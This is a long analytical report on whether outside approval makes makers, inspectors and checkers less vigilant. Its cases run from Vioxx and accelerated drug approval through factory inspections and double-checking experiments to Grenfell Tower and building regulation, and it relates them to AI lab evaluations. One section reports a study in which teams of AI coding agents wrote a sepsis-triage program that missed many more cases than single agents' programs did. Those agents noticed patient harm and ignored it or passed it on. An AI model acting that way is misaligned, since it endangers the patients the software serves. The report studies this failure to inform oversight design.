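The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. By March 2000, Merck had results from a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, designed to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than the older drug naproxen. The trial did show this, but in the final count 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protects the heart. It gave the data to the FDA in 2000, and in September 2001 the agency reprimanded the company for playing down the risk in its marketing. The agency couldn't order a new label and had to negotiate one, so the label did not include the heart attack findings until April 2002.

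In April 2001, Merck's own analysis of two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems found almost three times as many deaths on Vioxx as on placebo. The researchers Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal, who studied documents from later lawsuits, concluded that Merck had not given the FDA this analysis promptly. Merck disputed their account.

Merck finally withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial testing whether it prevented bowel polyps found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as on placebo. Merck had run this trial and the one in arthritis patients to support new claims for the drug, and it never completed a trial designed mainly to measure the risk to the heart. Legal immunity doesn't explain the lack of such a trial, since patients could sue, and Merck later agreed to a $4.85 billion settlement with them. Trust in the FDA's review doesn't explain it well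 either, because Merck had seen the warning signs in its own data. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety studies and label changes after approval.

### Why makers do less after approval

A maker might neglect its remaining safety work because it believes the FDA has already found any serious problem, but at least three other explanations don't depend on that belief.

Most of the evidence is consistent with weak enforcement. Deshmukh and colleagues note that drug companies face few consequences for delays, and Everhart and colleagues warn that manufacturers may conclude that the FDA will tolerate late reports. Most reports arrive on time, so the deadline can be met.

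Once patients can get a drug from their doctor, fewer will join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, so recruitment slows. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* describes this as a particular problem for rare diseases outside cancer, which have few patients to recruit. In the study by Deshmukh and colleagues, 15 of 16 trials outside cancer were late, compared with 39 of 84 cancer trials. In such cases, approval delays the evidence even if the company tries as hard as before. Recruitment can't explain late reports of device failures, however, because those reports don't require volunteers.

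Approval also changes what a company stands to gain from evidence. Suppose a drug would earn $40 million a month. Before approval, every month of delay in the trial costs the company $40 million in sales. After accelerated approval, the company already has those sales and could lose them if the trial goes badly. If there is a 25% chance that the result will force the drug off the market, delaying the result by a month is worth $10 million on average. Full approval has other advantages, such as fewer restrictions from insurers, so the real incentive to delay is weaker. But a company can respond to that incentive even when it knows its drug may not work.

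Some delays have more ordinary causes. BioPharma Dive reports that the inspector general blamed many delays on changes in standard treatment, which can make a trial's design obsolete, and on sales of drugs to new owners. Small companies may also need the income from approval to pay for the next trial. Stealth BioTherapeutics, whose drug Forzinity treats a disease with fewer than 150 known living patients in the US, had planned to fund its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval.

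### What would show that approval is the cause

Low effort after approval doesn't by itself establish crowding out, because the need for approval may have raised effort beforehand. Suppose a company would spend $10 million a year on safety research without a regulator. With one, it spends $50 million a year while seeking approval and $10 million a year afterwards. Its spending has fallen by 80%, but only to the level it would have chosen anyway. Crowding out would mean that it spent less than $10 million a year after approval. The records of late trials and reports contain no estimate of what companies would have done without a regulator.

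A somewhat closer comparison holds the regulator constant and varies how final the approval is. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* compares delays in the studies that companies had to complete after different kinds of approval. At the FDA, the median delay was zero for drugs with accelerated approval and 17.5 months for those with regular approval. At the European Medicines Agency, it was 6 months for drugs with conditional approval, the European counterpart of accelerated approval, and 29 months for those with regular approval. Companies may hurry more when they can still lose the approval, which is one argument for approvals that expire. But only 17 of the FDA approvals required such studies, the FDA may have watched the provisional approvals more closely, and it counted five cases as on time because it had released the company from the requirement.

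A proper test would compare similar products that had received thorough, light or no outside review but faced the same lawsuits, reporting duties and penalties. It would measure what the makers did, such as their spending on safety studies and how quickly they investigated complaints. The device reclassifications that Rogers studied come closest to such a test, but Rogers had to rely mostly on data about injuries and patents.

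Even that test wouldn't separate false reassurance from the other effects of approval. A regulator could separate them by approving every product on the same terms but telling a random half of the makers which known hazards its reviewers had not examined. If those makers then investigated the hazards more than the other half did, the other half had probably been relying on checks that nobody had made. Slow recruitment, weak enforcement and lost commercial interest would affect both groups alike, so they wouldn't explain the difference.

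## Experiments with inspectors, auditors and second checkers

Nobody seems to have run that test on drug or device makers, but researchers have studied what happens when an outside check starts, improves or stops. Most studies of whole firms find that inspectors and honest auditors make firms more careful, but studies of individuals often find that people become less careful when they know someone else is checking the same work.

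### Random workplace inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not inspected. Random selection matters because inspectors usually visit after an accident or a complaint, and injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection. A decline after an ordinary inspection may therefore have nothing to do with the inspection.

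Levine told Congress that annual injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. These figures imply that the average claim cost about 18% less, so serious injuries may have fallen more than minor ones. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. These results count against the Robens committee's view that routine inspections are usually unproductive, at least for small firms in dangerous trades (those studied averaged 34 employees).

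The researchers counted compensation claims instead of injuries in the firms' own logs because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs. In the late 1980s, the federal safety agency fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled.

A review by the US Department of Labor rated the evidence as only moderate. The researchers knew which firms the agency had selected, but not the full list it had selected from, so they chose comparison firms by matching industry, region and size. Some of these comparison firms may have been on the agency's list until an inspector decided to skip them. But injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

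A federal programme that did allocate some inspections at random had a similar result. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years. That was a 9% reduction, so a typical workplace would otherwise have had about 27. The programme targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to a summary of the trial published by the foundation Arnold Ventures.

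Injuries may have fallen without firms becoming more vigilant, because an inspector may have found an unguarded machine and made the firm fix it. Levine also mentions that the inspector may have told the firm something useful, or that the visit may have made people there think more about safety. Only this last explanation clearly involves a rise in the firm's own vigilance.

The comparison also can't show whether the agency's existence made every firm in California a little complacent, as the Robens committee feared. Inspected and uninspected firms alike knew that the agency might visit, so any such complacency would have affected both groups equally. The researchers measured only the effect of a visit on firms already subject to inspection.

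### A continuing threat and a one-time permission

California's inspection visits may have helped because the inspectors weren't approving anything. Suppose controlling a hazard costs a firm $8,000 a year, the fine for neglecting it is $50,000, and inspectors have a 20% chance of visiting in any given year. Neglect then costs the firm an average of $10,000 a year in fines, so it is cheaper to control the hazard every year. If the agency instead inspected the firm once before it opened and never returned, the firm could save $8,000 a year by neglecting the hazard after approval, though fear of lawsuits or accidents might deter it.

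A firm is also unlikely to think that an inspector it sees once every few years is looking out for hazards on its behalf, but after a long and detailed review it can more easily believe that the reviewers found every problem.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Outside checks can also fail because the examiner has reasons to be lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement over two years.

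The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers then remeasured pollution at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. Duflo and colleagues found that 59% did. Auditors typically reported emissions just below the limit. Duflo and colleagues also found that auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant under the new arrangement. The plants then reduced their pollution, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

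The plants' response fits the condition from the worked example, that an outside check raises effort when the consequences of being caught are serious enough. But all the plants had an auditor, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved without one. It also can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements mattered most, because the new arrangement introduced them together. A plant that pollutes too much can easily find that out for itself, and auditors who make a company admit to a known problem won't necessarily make it search for unknown ones.

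### Small companies without an outside audit of their controls

American financial law allows a comparison closer to this report's question, between companies that only check themselves and companies that also face an outside check. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of listed companies have had to assess their own financial controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Larger companies must also have an outside auditor examine those controls, but Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from this audit in 2010. If the outside audit crowded out managers' own checks, exempt companies should be better at finding their own weaknesses.

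Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, found signs that some companies are less vigilant without external sign-off. They estimated that companies exempt from an auditor's review of their internal controls saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but lost $719 million in future earnings because some failed to disclose and fix weak controls. These totals depend on a statistical estimate of how many companies had weaknesses they didn't report.

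*Integration of Internal Control and Financial Statement Audits* (Bhaskar, Schroeder and Shepardson, 2019) is less favourable to the audits. It found that small companies whose auditors examined the controls as well as the accounts were more likely than other small companies to publish accounts with serious errors. A likely reason is that some auditors tested the controls poorly, decided that they worked, and then checked the accounts less thoroughly. If so, the false reassurance affected the examiner more than the company. Both studies compare companies that differ in size and probably in other ways, so neither is as convincing as a randomised trial.

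### Local monitoring of French nuclear plants

In France, local commissions that monitor nuclear plants but have no power to punish them led the plants to report more incidents, but apparently not to prevent more of them. Since 2006, each French department (a unit of local government) with a nuclear plant has had to fund a commission. Local politicians hold at least half of the seats, and the rest go to environmental groups, the plant's unions and people with relevant expertise. The commissions question plant managers and tell the public what they learn, and they can hire independent experts. Their annual budgets range from €5,000, barely enough for two meetings, to more than €190,000.

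In *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017) studied how these budgets affected the minor safety incidents that managers must report to the national regulator, using data on 50 reactors between 2008 and 2015. Budgets may be larger where people already distrust the plant, which would distort a simple comparison. The researchers therefore used budget changes that resulted from errors in the departments' revenue forecasts, since those errors have nothing to do with how well anyone runs a reactor.

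Giving a commission an extra €2,000 a year led to about 1% more reported incidents. That could mean managers were more honest or more was going wrong. To tell which, Bizet and colleagues looked at how reliably the reactors ran and at automatic reactor shutdowns, which managers can't hide because they change the plant's electricity output. They found no significant change in the care managers took over safety, so they attribute the extra reports to greater honesty.

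Reporting hazards is part of vigilance, so this is a limited form of crowding in. The researchers had only 234 yearly records of reactors, so they could have missed a small improvement in safety itself. Besides the commission, managers had to fear the national regulator, which inspects the plants and can have the operator prosecuted for hiding incidents.

### People who share a checking task

People often try less hard on a shared task than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, looked for this effect among people who were monitoring an automated system while doing other tasks. Some worked alone. Others worked in pairs, with both partners monitoring the same system, and expected the experimenters to judge only the pair's joint result. People in pairs checked the system less often, and each found 25% fewer of its failures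 than people working alone.

Even the two partners' combined results were no better than those of one person working alone. Each partner found 25% fewer failures than a lone monitor. If their misses had been independent, they should still have found more together, unless lone monitors were catching nearly 90% of the failures. The partners may therefore have tended to miss the same ones. In another group, people worked in pairs but expected feedback on their individual performance, with no threat of a fine. Each of them monitored about as well as someone working alone, and together the partners found more failures than one person did.

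Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half of the students worked alone, while the others received boards that a robot had apparently inspected first. The researchers had actually chosen the robot's marks in advance. These covered every defect on the first 240 pictures but missed five on the last 80. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

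Yet both groups spent about the same time on each picture, looked at about the same share of it, and believed they had worked hard. The researchers think the students with the robot were looking without paying full attention. If the same thing happens in companies, a manager or regulator who counts hours of testing could miss the decline.

The robot and student together still did better than a student alone. They would have caught about 22 of the 24 defects in the last 80 pictures, assuming the students kept the robot's correct marks. Students working alone caught about 80%, or 19 of the 24.

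How carefully a checker works may depend on what they can see of the other person's work. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to search for a rare letter hidden in noisy images, a task meant to resemble reading mammograms. When two people searched the same images without seeing each other's results, neither slackened. Pairs found 6.4 of every nine targets, while people working alone found 3.6.

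In another experiment, the second searcher saw marks that supposedly came from the first. Second searchers spent 7.0 seconds on an image, compared with 8.9 for first searchers and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second searchers was statistically significant. First searchers knew that their partner would see their marks, and their longer times hint that people can try harder when someone else will see their work. Cymek also describes an earlier experiment in which people had two other tasks to do at the same time, and second checkers who saw a reliable partner's verdicts cut their own checking substantially.

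A developer resembles the first searcher when it tests its model before the outside examiner does, and is more like the second once it has seen the examiner's clean result. The experiments therefore give more reason to worry about the developer's care after the evaluation than before it. They also give reason to worry about an examiner who reads the developer's favourable results before starting.

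### Nurses who double-check medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. The nurses are supposed to check independently but rarely do. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study of more than 5,000 doses at a children's hospital in Australia. Hospital rules required an independent double check for about 3,600 of them, but only 1% of those received one. In 93% of cases, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check, such as the name of the drug. Among doses that required a double check, those that got one had about as many errors as those that didn't.

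Errors were less likely when nurses chose to double-check a dose. The nurses may have known when a second opinion would help, but the evidence is observational, so other differences between the doses may explain the result.

Westbrook and colleagues also ran a trial in which 82 nurses prepared medicines with planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes with an independent double check. Nurses checking alone caught 66% of the errors, and pairs caught 78%. Pairs would have caught about 89% if each nurse had done as well as a nurse working alone and their misses had been independent of each other. The second check provided only about half of that possible improvement.

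The whole benefit came from experienced nurses; pairs with less than five years' experience did no better than a single nurse. The less experienced nurses also caught more errors alone than as the first of two checkers, which conflicts with Cymek's finding that first checkers don't slacken. Perhaps junior nurses rely on their colleagues in a way that strangers in a laboratory don't rely on each other.

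Westbrook argues that hospitals should stop requiring double checks, partly because each takes six to nine minutes of nursing time. That is a judgement about how best to use nurses, and the trial doesn't show that a properly independent second check is useless. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), an earlier simulation, found that double-checking helped nurses catch a wrong dose, though only 7 of 21 pairs who double-checked noticed it, compared with 2 of 22 who used a single check.

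*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology. Two people did not detect more errors than one in any of them. In Cymek's later experiments (2024), however, pairs found nearly twice as many targets.

In the survey *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, 28% of nurses agreed that the double check was often a superficial routine, and 18% said it gave a false sense of safety. Only 7% thought there were too many checks.

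### When control and accountability backfire

People may also work less hard because they resent control. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, paired students in a game where one player had 120 points and could give some to a partner, who received double. The partner could require a minimum or let the player choose freely. When the available minimum was 5 points, players gave an average of about 25 if they could choose freely and only 12 if the partner imposed the minimum. But when the minimum was 20, players gave more if it was imposed, about 25 points instead of 17.

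Players gave more when the experimenters had set the minimum than when their partner had. They seemed to resent their partner's distrust, which a rule that applies to every company expresses less directly. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) repeated the experiment and found that the resentment was usually too weak to cancel the benefit of the minimum. This makes resentment a less likely cause of crowding out than reliance on the examiner.

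Having to explain oneself can improve judgement, but only under certain conditions. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a review of the research, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that people think most carefully if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about both accuracy and how people reached their conclusions. People tend to say what they know the audience wants to hear, and to defend a decision they have already committed to.

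An AI lab would meet most of these conditions if it had to explain its testing methods to expert examiners and knew this before testing began. It would not if it knew exactly which test it had to pass, or if it answered questions only after announcing a release date.

### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

The Robens committee saw a weakened sense of responsibility inside companies. This effect, known as diffusion of responsibility, also appears among AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, one of five made by Anthropic. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least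 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points with two other models, and no more than about 5 points with the remaining two.

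To find out why, the researchers had a language model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Agents who noticed a problem outside their own part of the program were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Across the five models, differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the safety gap. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between teams and single agents, because the researchers didn't assign the behaviours at random.

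In another version, the project manager named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it. On average, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over ordinary teams, about enough to close the gap. Combining a safety lead with a written statement of the safety requirements raised it by 32 points. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably help either.

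The results were less clear on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. The gaps ranged from 3 to 17 points, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. None of the teams faced an outside examiner, so the experiment is better evidence about how responsibility gets lost inside a developer than about whether a developer relies on a regulator.

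### Why firms and individual checkers respond differently

Penalties probably explain much of the conflict between the two groups of studies. Firms in California and Gujarat could expect trouble from the regulator if an outsider found a violation. In Cymek's 2018 experiment, people who expected only a joint result lost nothing by missing a failure, and those who expected individual feedback didn't slacken. Bizet and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Telle (2013) in which fines made firms report more of their own violations but more frequent audits did not.

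Penalties can't be the whole explanation, because nurses seldom carry out the independent checks their hospital requires, even though a nurse who gives a child the wrong dose may face serious consequences. But when two nurses have approved a dose, each can blame the other, so the expected penalty for either may be smaller than it looks.

The studies also differ in what they compare and measure. Researchers who study firms usually compare a stricter or more recent check with a weaker one, and count the faults the outsider finds as part of the improvement. Researchers who study individuals compare having a second checker with having none, and measure each person's own contribution. Both sets of results could therefore be true of the same company. For example, inspectors might reduce its accidents by 9% while its engineers search a little less carefully than they would without inspectors.

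If a lab's model has had a clean evaluation, nobody will test it again, and a missed hazard would have only minor consequences for the lab, the experiments on individuals may be the better guide. The lab is more like the firms in California and Gujarat if evaluators can return without warning and any hazard they find would have serious consequences for it.

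## Building approval and the Grenfell Tower fire

The nurses and laboratory volunteers shared their task with one other checker, but a large building project has many more. After a disaster, a public inquiry can ask each of them whose work they relied on. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry did this in unusual detail after a fire in the west London block of flats on 14 June 2017 killed 72 people.

### How building control works

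Building control is the system for checking that building work meets safety regulations. When Grenfell Tower was refurbished between 2012 and 2016, anyone planning such work in England could ask either the local council or a private approved inspector to check it. If they chose the council, the designer submitted plans showing that the work would comply. The council had five weeks to pass or reject them, or two months by agreement. A surveyor then visited the site from time to time, and the council issued a completion certificate at the end.

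According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024), the certificate is evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that the work met the listed requirements. It means that the council took reasonable steps and was satisfied that the work complied, not that anyone inspected every panel. The people who did the work remain responsible for complying with the requirements.

The regulations mostly set outcomes, such as the requirement that a building's external walls "adequately resist the spread of fire". Official guidance offered two ways of achieving this on buildings over 18 metres tall. Designers could follow rules for each material, including a rule that insulation be of limited combustibility, or rely on a large fire test of the whole wall system. But following the guidance didn't guarantee compliance with the regulations, so somebody still had to judge whether a particular wall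 was safe.

### Who relied on whom

The refurbishment covered Grenfell Tower in combustible insulation and panels with a polyethylene core between two thin aluminium sheets. The inquiry found that the panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast.

The architect, Studio E, had no significant experience of cladding high-rise housing. Its contract made it responsible for choosing the materials, but Bruce Sounes, who ran the project, assumed the panels were suitable because other buildings had used them. Having Exova, a fire engineering firm, on the project also reassured Studio E, but it never asked Exova whether the cladding materials were suitable, and Exova never finished the part of its fire strategy that should have covered the outside walls. Sounes thought confirming compliance was mainly building control's job. The colleague who took over from him assumed Sounes had checked the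 materials.

Rydon, the main contractor, had promised that the finished building would comply with the regulations. None of its staff on the project knew those regulations in any depth, and it decided not to hire a fire engineer. Its contracts manager believed that building control would identify any defects in the design. Rydon also assumed that its cladding subcontractor, Harley, would point out problems in Studio E's work, but never asked Harley whether it had looked for any.

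Harley assumed that Studio E had checked the specified materials. Harley's owner, Ray Bailey, said he ultimately expected building control to settle doubtful questions. He also thought his own design manager had checked the materials, but the design manager said he had never considered the question. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that Harley thought everyone involved in the design except itself was responsible for fire safety.

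The council's surveyor, John Hoban, trusted these same companies. He approved plans that identified neither the panels nor the insulation, and he was reassured because none of the experienced professionals had raised a concern. He visited less often while Harley was installing the cladding, partly because he was overworked and partly because he trusted the people on site. He didn't visit between 15 May and 17 August 2015. In July 2016 he had the completion certificate issued, believing the building complied.

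If four independent checkers each caught half of all dangerous faults, only about 6% would get past all of them. At Grenfell, the architect, the two contractors and the surveyor relied on one another and on a shared belief that the materials were commonly used, so their four checks gave little more protection than one.

### Product certificates and concealment

All of them could also have consulted a certificate for the panels from the British Board of Agrément, a private certification body. Its first page could suggest that the panels met the official guidance on how fast flames spread across a surface. According to later pages, this rating applied only to a particular grey/green finish, which the Grenfell panels didn't have, and the certificate alone couldn't show how a whole wall would behave in a fire. Sounes didn't read it carefully, and Harley at most glanced at it during the project.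 Hoban said he had probably read only the first page, though the inquiry doubted he had looked at it at all. Even the inquiry's own expert architect first thought it was reasonable to rely on the first page, but he changed his mind while giving evidence.

The main insulation, Celotex RS5000, was a similar case. Its marketing described it as suitable for buildings over 18 metres, but this was true only of walls identical to the one Celotex had tested. The wall at Grenfell was different, and neither the designers nor building control compared the two.

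Most of these people were careless, but they seem to have believed that the materials were safe, an excuse the manufacturers did not have. The inquiry found that Arconic, which made the panels, had concealed for years how badly they burned when folded into the box-like shape used at Grenfell. Arconic denies misleading anyone. Celotex passed its fire test with the help of fire-resistant boards, which it left out of its published description of the test. Kingspan, which made a small part of the insulation, used a test of one wall design to sell its product for tall buildings in general.

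A company that hides a danger has already found it, so concealment is a different problem from crowding out, where a company stops looking for dangers because it trusts the examiner too much. Making the architect's duties clearer would do little about a dishonest manufacturer. To catch one, certifiers need to see every test result, including the failures, or run tests themselves. But careless reliance on certificates makes concealment more profitable, because a manufacturer that misleads one certifier also misleads everyone who trusts the certificate.

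Harley's conduct is harder to classify. In October 2014, its design manager attended a presentation that covered cladding fires abroad and mentioned fire-resistant panels. The next day, his brother, who also worked at Harley, asked Arconic about panels with fire-resistant cores. The inquiry thought Harley knew more about the danger than it admitted. Harley also replaced some of the Celotex insulation with Kingspan's without telling Rydon at first.

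### Did building control make the companies careless?

The companies' testimony is consistent with crowding out, but they had an obvious motive to say they had relied on the council. Many of their staff also lacked the knowledge to check the cladding, and would have lacked it even if there had been no building control. Another contractor warned Studio E against combustible insulation in January 2013, and Studio E specified it anyway. The inquiry, like any held after a disaster, couldn't compare the project with similar ones that had no outside check.

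The evidence that the examiner relied on the companies is stronger. Hoban admitted serious failings and accepted that he had no right to assume the designers had checked the materials. The inquiry found that he had allowed himself to be "lulled into a false sense of security". It also criticised a widespread belief in the industry that building control exists to serve applicants. Hoban wanted to "work with" the applicant, so he did not reject the incomplete plans, and his manager saw little point in rejecting such plans when building could continue regardless.

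### New Zealand's leaky homes

New Zealand had a slower disaster after it changed its building rules and who could inspect buildings. The Building Act 1991 replaced detailed instructions with required outcomes, such as a wall that keeps out water. It also let private certifiers compete with councils. According to *Regulating the Building Industry*, this was meant to improve service for people who needed inspections. Over the next decade, builders put up many houses whose cladding let water in but didn't let it drain or dry, and the timber frames rotted.

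Zuccollo and Hensen's *Weathertight buildings* (2012) cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the liability, while AUT's *NZ has a $2.5b building defect problem* uses a figure of NZ$47 billion for the crisis. The trade magazine Build reports that owners had lodged claims for 12,822 properties with the government's dispute service by January 2021.

Private certifiers depended on builders for their fees, much like the pollution auditors in Gujarat, and so had a reason to be lenient. But their leniency can't be the whole explanation, because councils also approved many leaky houses. Builders had also started using untreated timber, which rots faster, and popular designs left out the eaves that keep rain off the walls. Because these changes overlapped, the episode can't show how much damage each one did. In an official investigation, Don Hunn blamed the period's politics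 in part. In extracts edited by Laxon for the New Zealand Herald, he describes the Act as a product of the "laissez-faire philosophy" of the 1980s and early 1990s.

Councils paid because New Zealand courts, unlike American ones, held them liable to homeowners for careless approvals and inspections. The law firm Hesketh Henry (2018) explains that the courts later applied the same duty to commercial buildings. New Zealand also uses joint and several liability, so any party at fault may have to pay for the entire loss. Suppose a court awards a homeowner $500,000 and finds the builder 80% at fault and the council 20%. If the builder's company no longer exists, the council pays the full $500,000 instead of $100,000. Many building companies had closed by the time the leaks appeared.

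Such a rule protects homeowners and gives councils a strong reason to inspect carefully. But it does little to make builders careful if they can close their companies and leave the council to pay. The government plans to make each party pay only for its own share of the fault. The homeowner in the example would then lose $400,000, so the proposals described in Horowhenua District Council's *Building system reform* include mandatory warranties for new homes and compulsory insurance for designers.

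### Hackitt and the Building Safety Act

After Grenfell, the British government asked Judith Hackitt, a former chair of the national workplace safety regulator, to review building regulation. Her final report in 2018 described an industry in which responsibilities were unclear and companies exploited ambiguous rules to build as quickly and cheaply as possible. Like the Robens committee, she wanted the people who create a risk to be responsible for managing it. The government also banned combustible materials from the outside walls of new high-rise flats, so that less depends on anyone's judgement.

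The Building Safety Act 2022 gave legal duties to several parties, including the client who orders the work, a principal designer and a principal contractor. For most residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall, it also took away the client's choice of inspector. A new Building Safety Regulator must now approve the design before construction starts (gateway two), so incomplete plans can hold up the whole project. It must also approve the finished building before people move in (gateway three).

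Naming a principal designer resembles naming a safety lead in the experiment with teams of AI agents. Naming a lead helped there, while telling every agent that it was responsible did not. But a formal duty isn't enough by itself. Studio E's contract already required it to seek to ensure that all designs complied, and the firm misunderstood what that meant. The new duties have more force because breaking them can be a crime and a client must take steps to ensure that the people it appoints are competent.

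### Delays and rejected applications

Gateway two has been slow. The regulator is supposed to decide within 12 weeks for new buildings and eight for work on existing ones. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) shows that in the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026, the median approval time for new buildings was 20 weeks. Decisions on removing dangerous cladding and similar repairs took 32 weeks, down from 44 a year earlier. Delays to these repairs may leave residents living with the danger for longer.

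NFRC's *Navigating Gateway Two* (2026) reports that the regulator approved only 32% of applications between November 2025 and January 2026. The approval rate was 92% by autumn 2026, but the regulator had by then stopped counting invalid applications, according to Specification Online's *Continued positive momentum with remediation in focus* (2026). These applications lack basic safety information, and the regulator usually turns them away within about a week.

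Adding them back makes the improvement much smaller. The Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals delays at Gateway Two* (2026) gives an approval rate of 71% for February to May 2026, based on 323 decisions, but another 298 applications were invalid or withdrawn. Counting those, the regulator approved about 37%. The trade body FIS (2026) published a breakdown for May to August, which gives the following rates:

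| Type of work | Approved, as a share of valid applications decided | Approved, counting invalid and withdrawn applications (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New buildings | 91% | 68% |
| Internal refurbishments | 77% | 30% |
| Repairs to unsafe buildings | 85% | 72% |
| Health service buildings | 84% | 57% |
| All | 82% | 44% |

So the comparable overall rate rose from about 32% to 37% and then 44%. The official rate reached 92% in the autumn, but the regulator's summary for that period doesn't include the number of invalid gateway two applications.

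New buildings show the clearest sign of better applications. NFRC reports that from November 2025 to January 2026, the regulator made 39 decisions on new buildings and found 56% of the applications invalid. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data April to June 2026* (2026) gives 11 out of 54, or about 20%, for that later period. But the unit that handles these applications had started work only in August 2025. It could turn away an invalid application in a week, whereas an approval took months, so invalid applications would have made up a larger share of its early decisions even if the early applications had been no worse than later ones.

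### Did applicants' own work improve?

A higher approval rate could mean that designers now check their work more carefully, or that the regulator gives them more help. The regulator links the rise partly to better guidance, better procedures and more contact with applicants. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (December 2025) also describes managing contested older applications until they were resolved instead of rejecting them. If the regulator's staff find gaps and explain how to fill them, the final designs may be safer without designers being any more vigilant.

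The many invalid applications might be a form of crowding out. An applicant who expects a quick list of missing documents may leave the checking to the regulator, since being turned away delays the project by little more than a week. In the earlier worked example, the developer worked harder than it would alone only when it stood to lose a lot if the examiner caught it. But some applicants may instead misunderstand the new rules, and the published figures don't separate the two causes.

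The regulator reports that well-prepared applications move about 50% faster, so it does reward careful preparation. Independent engineers could test whether applicants have responded by grading a random sample of each year's applications as first submitted, without knowing the dates. Approval rates don't show this, or whether builders follow the approved designs. By November 2026, none of the new buildings that had passed gateway two had reached a final assessment at gateway three.

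### Hurricanes and building codes

Grenfell and the leaky homes are failures of building approval, but codes and inspections can also prevent much damage. When Hurricane Andrew devastated parts of South Florida in 1992, the local building code was one of the strictest in the United States, but builders had often ignored it and inspectors had missed the violations. Florida then tightened its rules and enforcement, and a statewide code took effect in 2002. Simmons, Czajkowski and Done estimated in 2018 that the statewide code had reduced insured losses from windstorms by up to 72%.

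The Institute for Business & Home Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found a similar difference after Hurricane Charley in 2004. Owners of houses built under the stricter standards of the mid-1990s made 60% fewer claims, and their claims were 42% smaller on average. Together, these imply losses about 77% lower per house. Newer houses also have newer roofs, which would resist wind better under any code, and this may explain some of the difference.

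These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that codes and inspections make builders so careless that houses become less safe overall. But codes and inspections are well suited to wind. Engineers know how to keep a roof on in a hurricane, the code can specify the nails and connectors, and an inspector can check that the builder used them. By contrast, the rule for Grenfell's walls required someone to judge how an unfamiliar combination of materials would burn. Florida's losses also can't show whether builders became less careful about hazards the code didn't cover.

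## Certified products that failed

The Grenfell inquiry found both careless reliance on approvals and concealment, but only the careless reliance could be crowding out. An examiner may also approve a dangerous product because it knows too little or is too close to the maker, however hard the maker works. Four other disasters help distinguish these explanations because official investigators or courts examined what was approved, what the maker knew, whether it had relied on the approval, and who paid.

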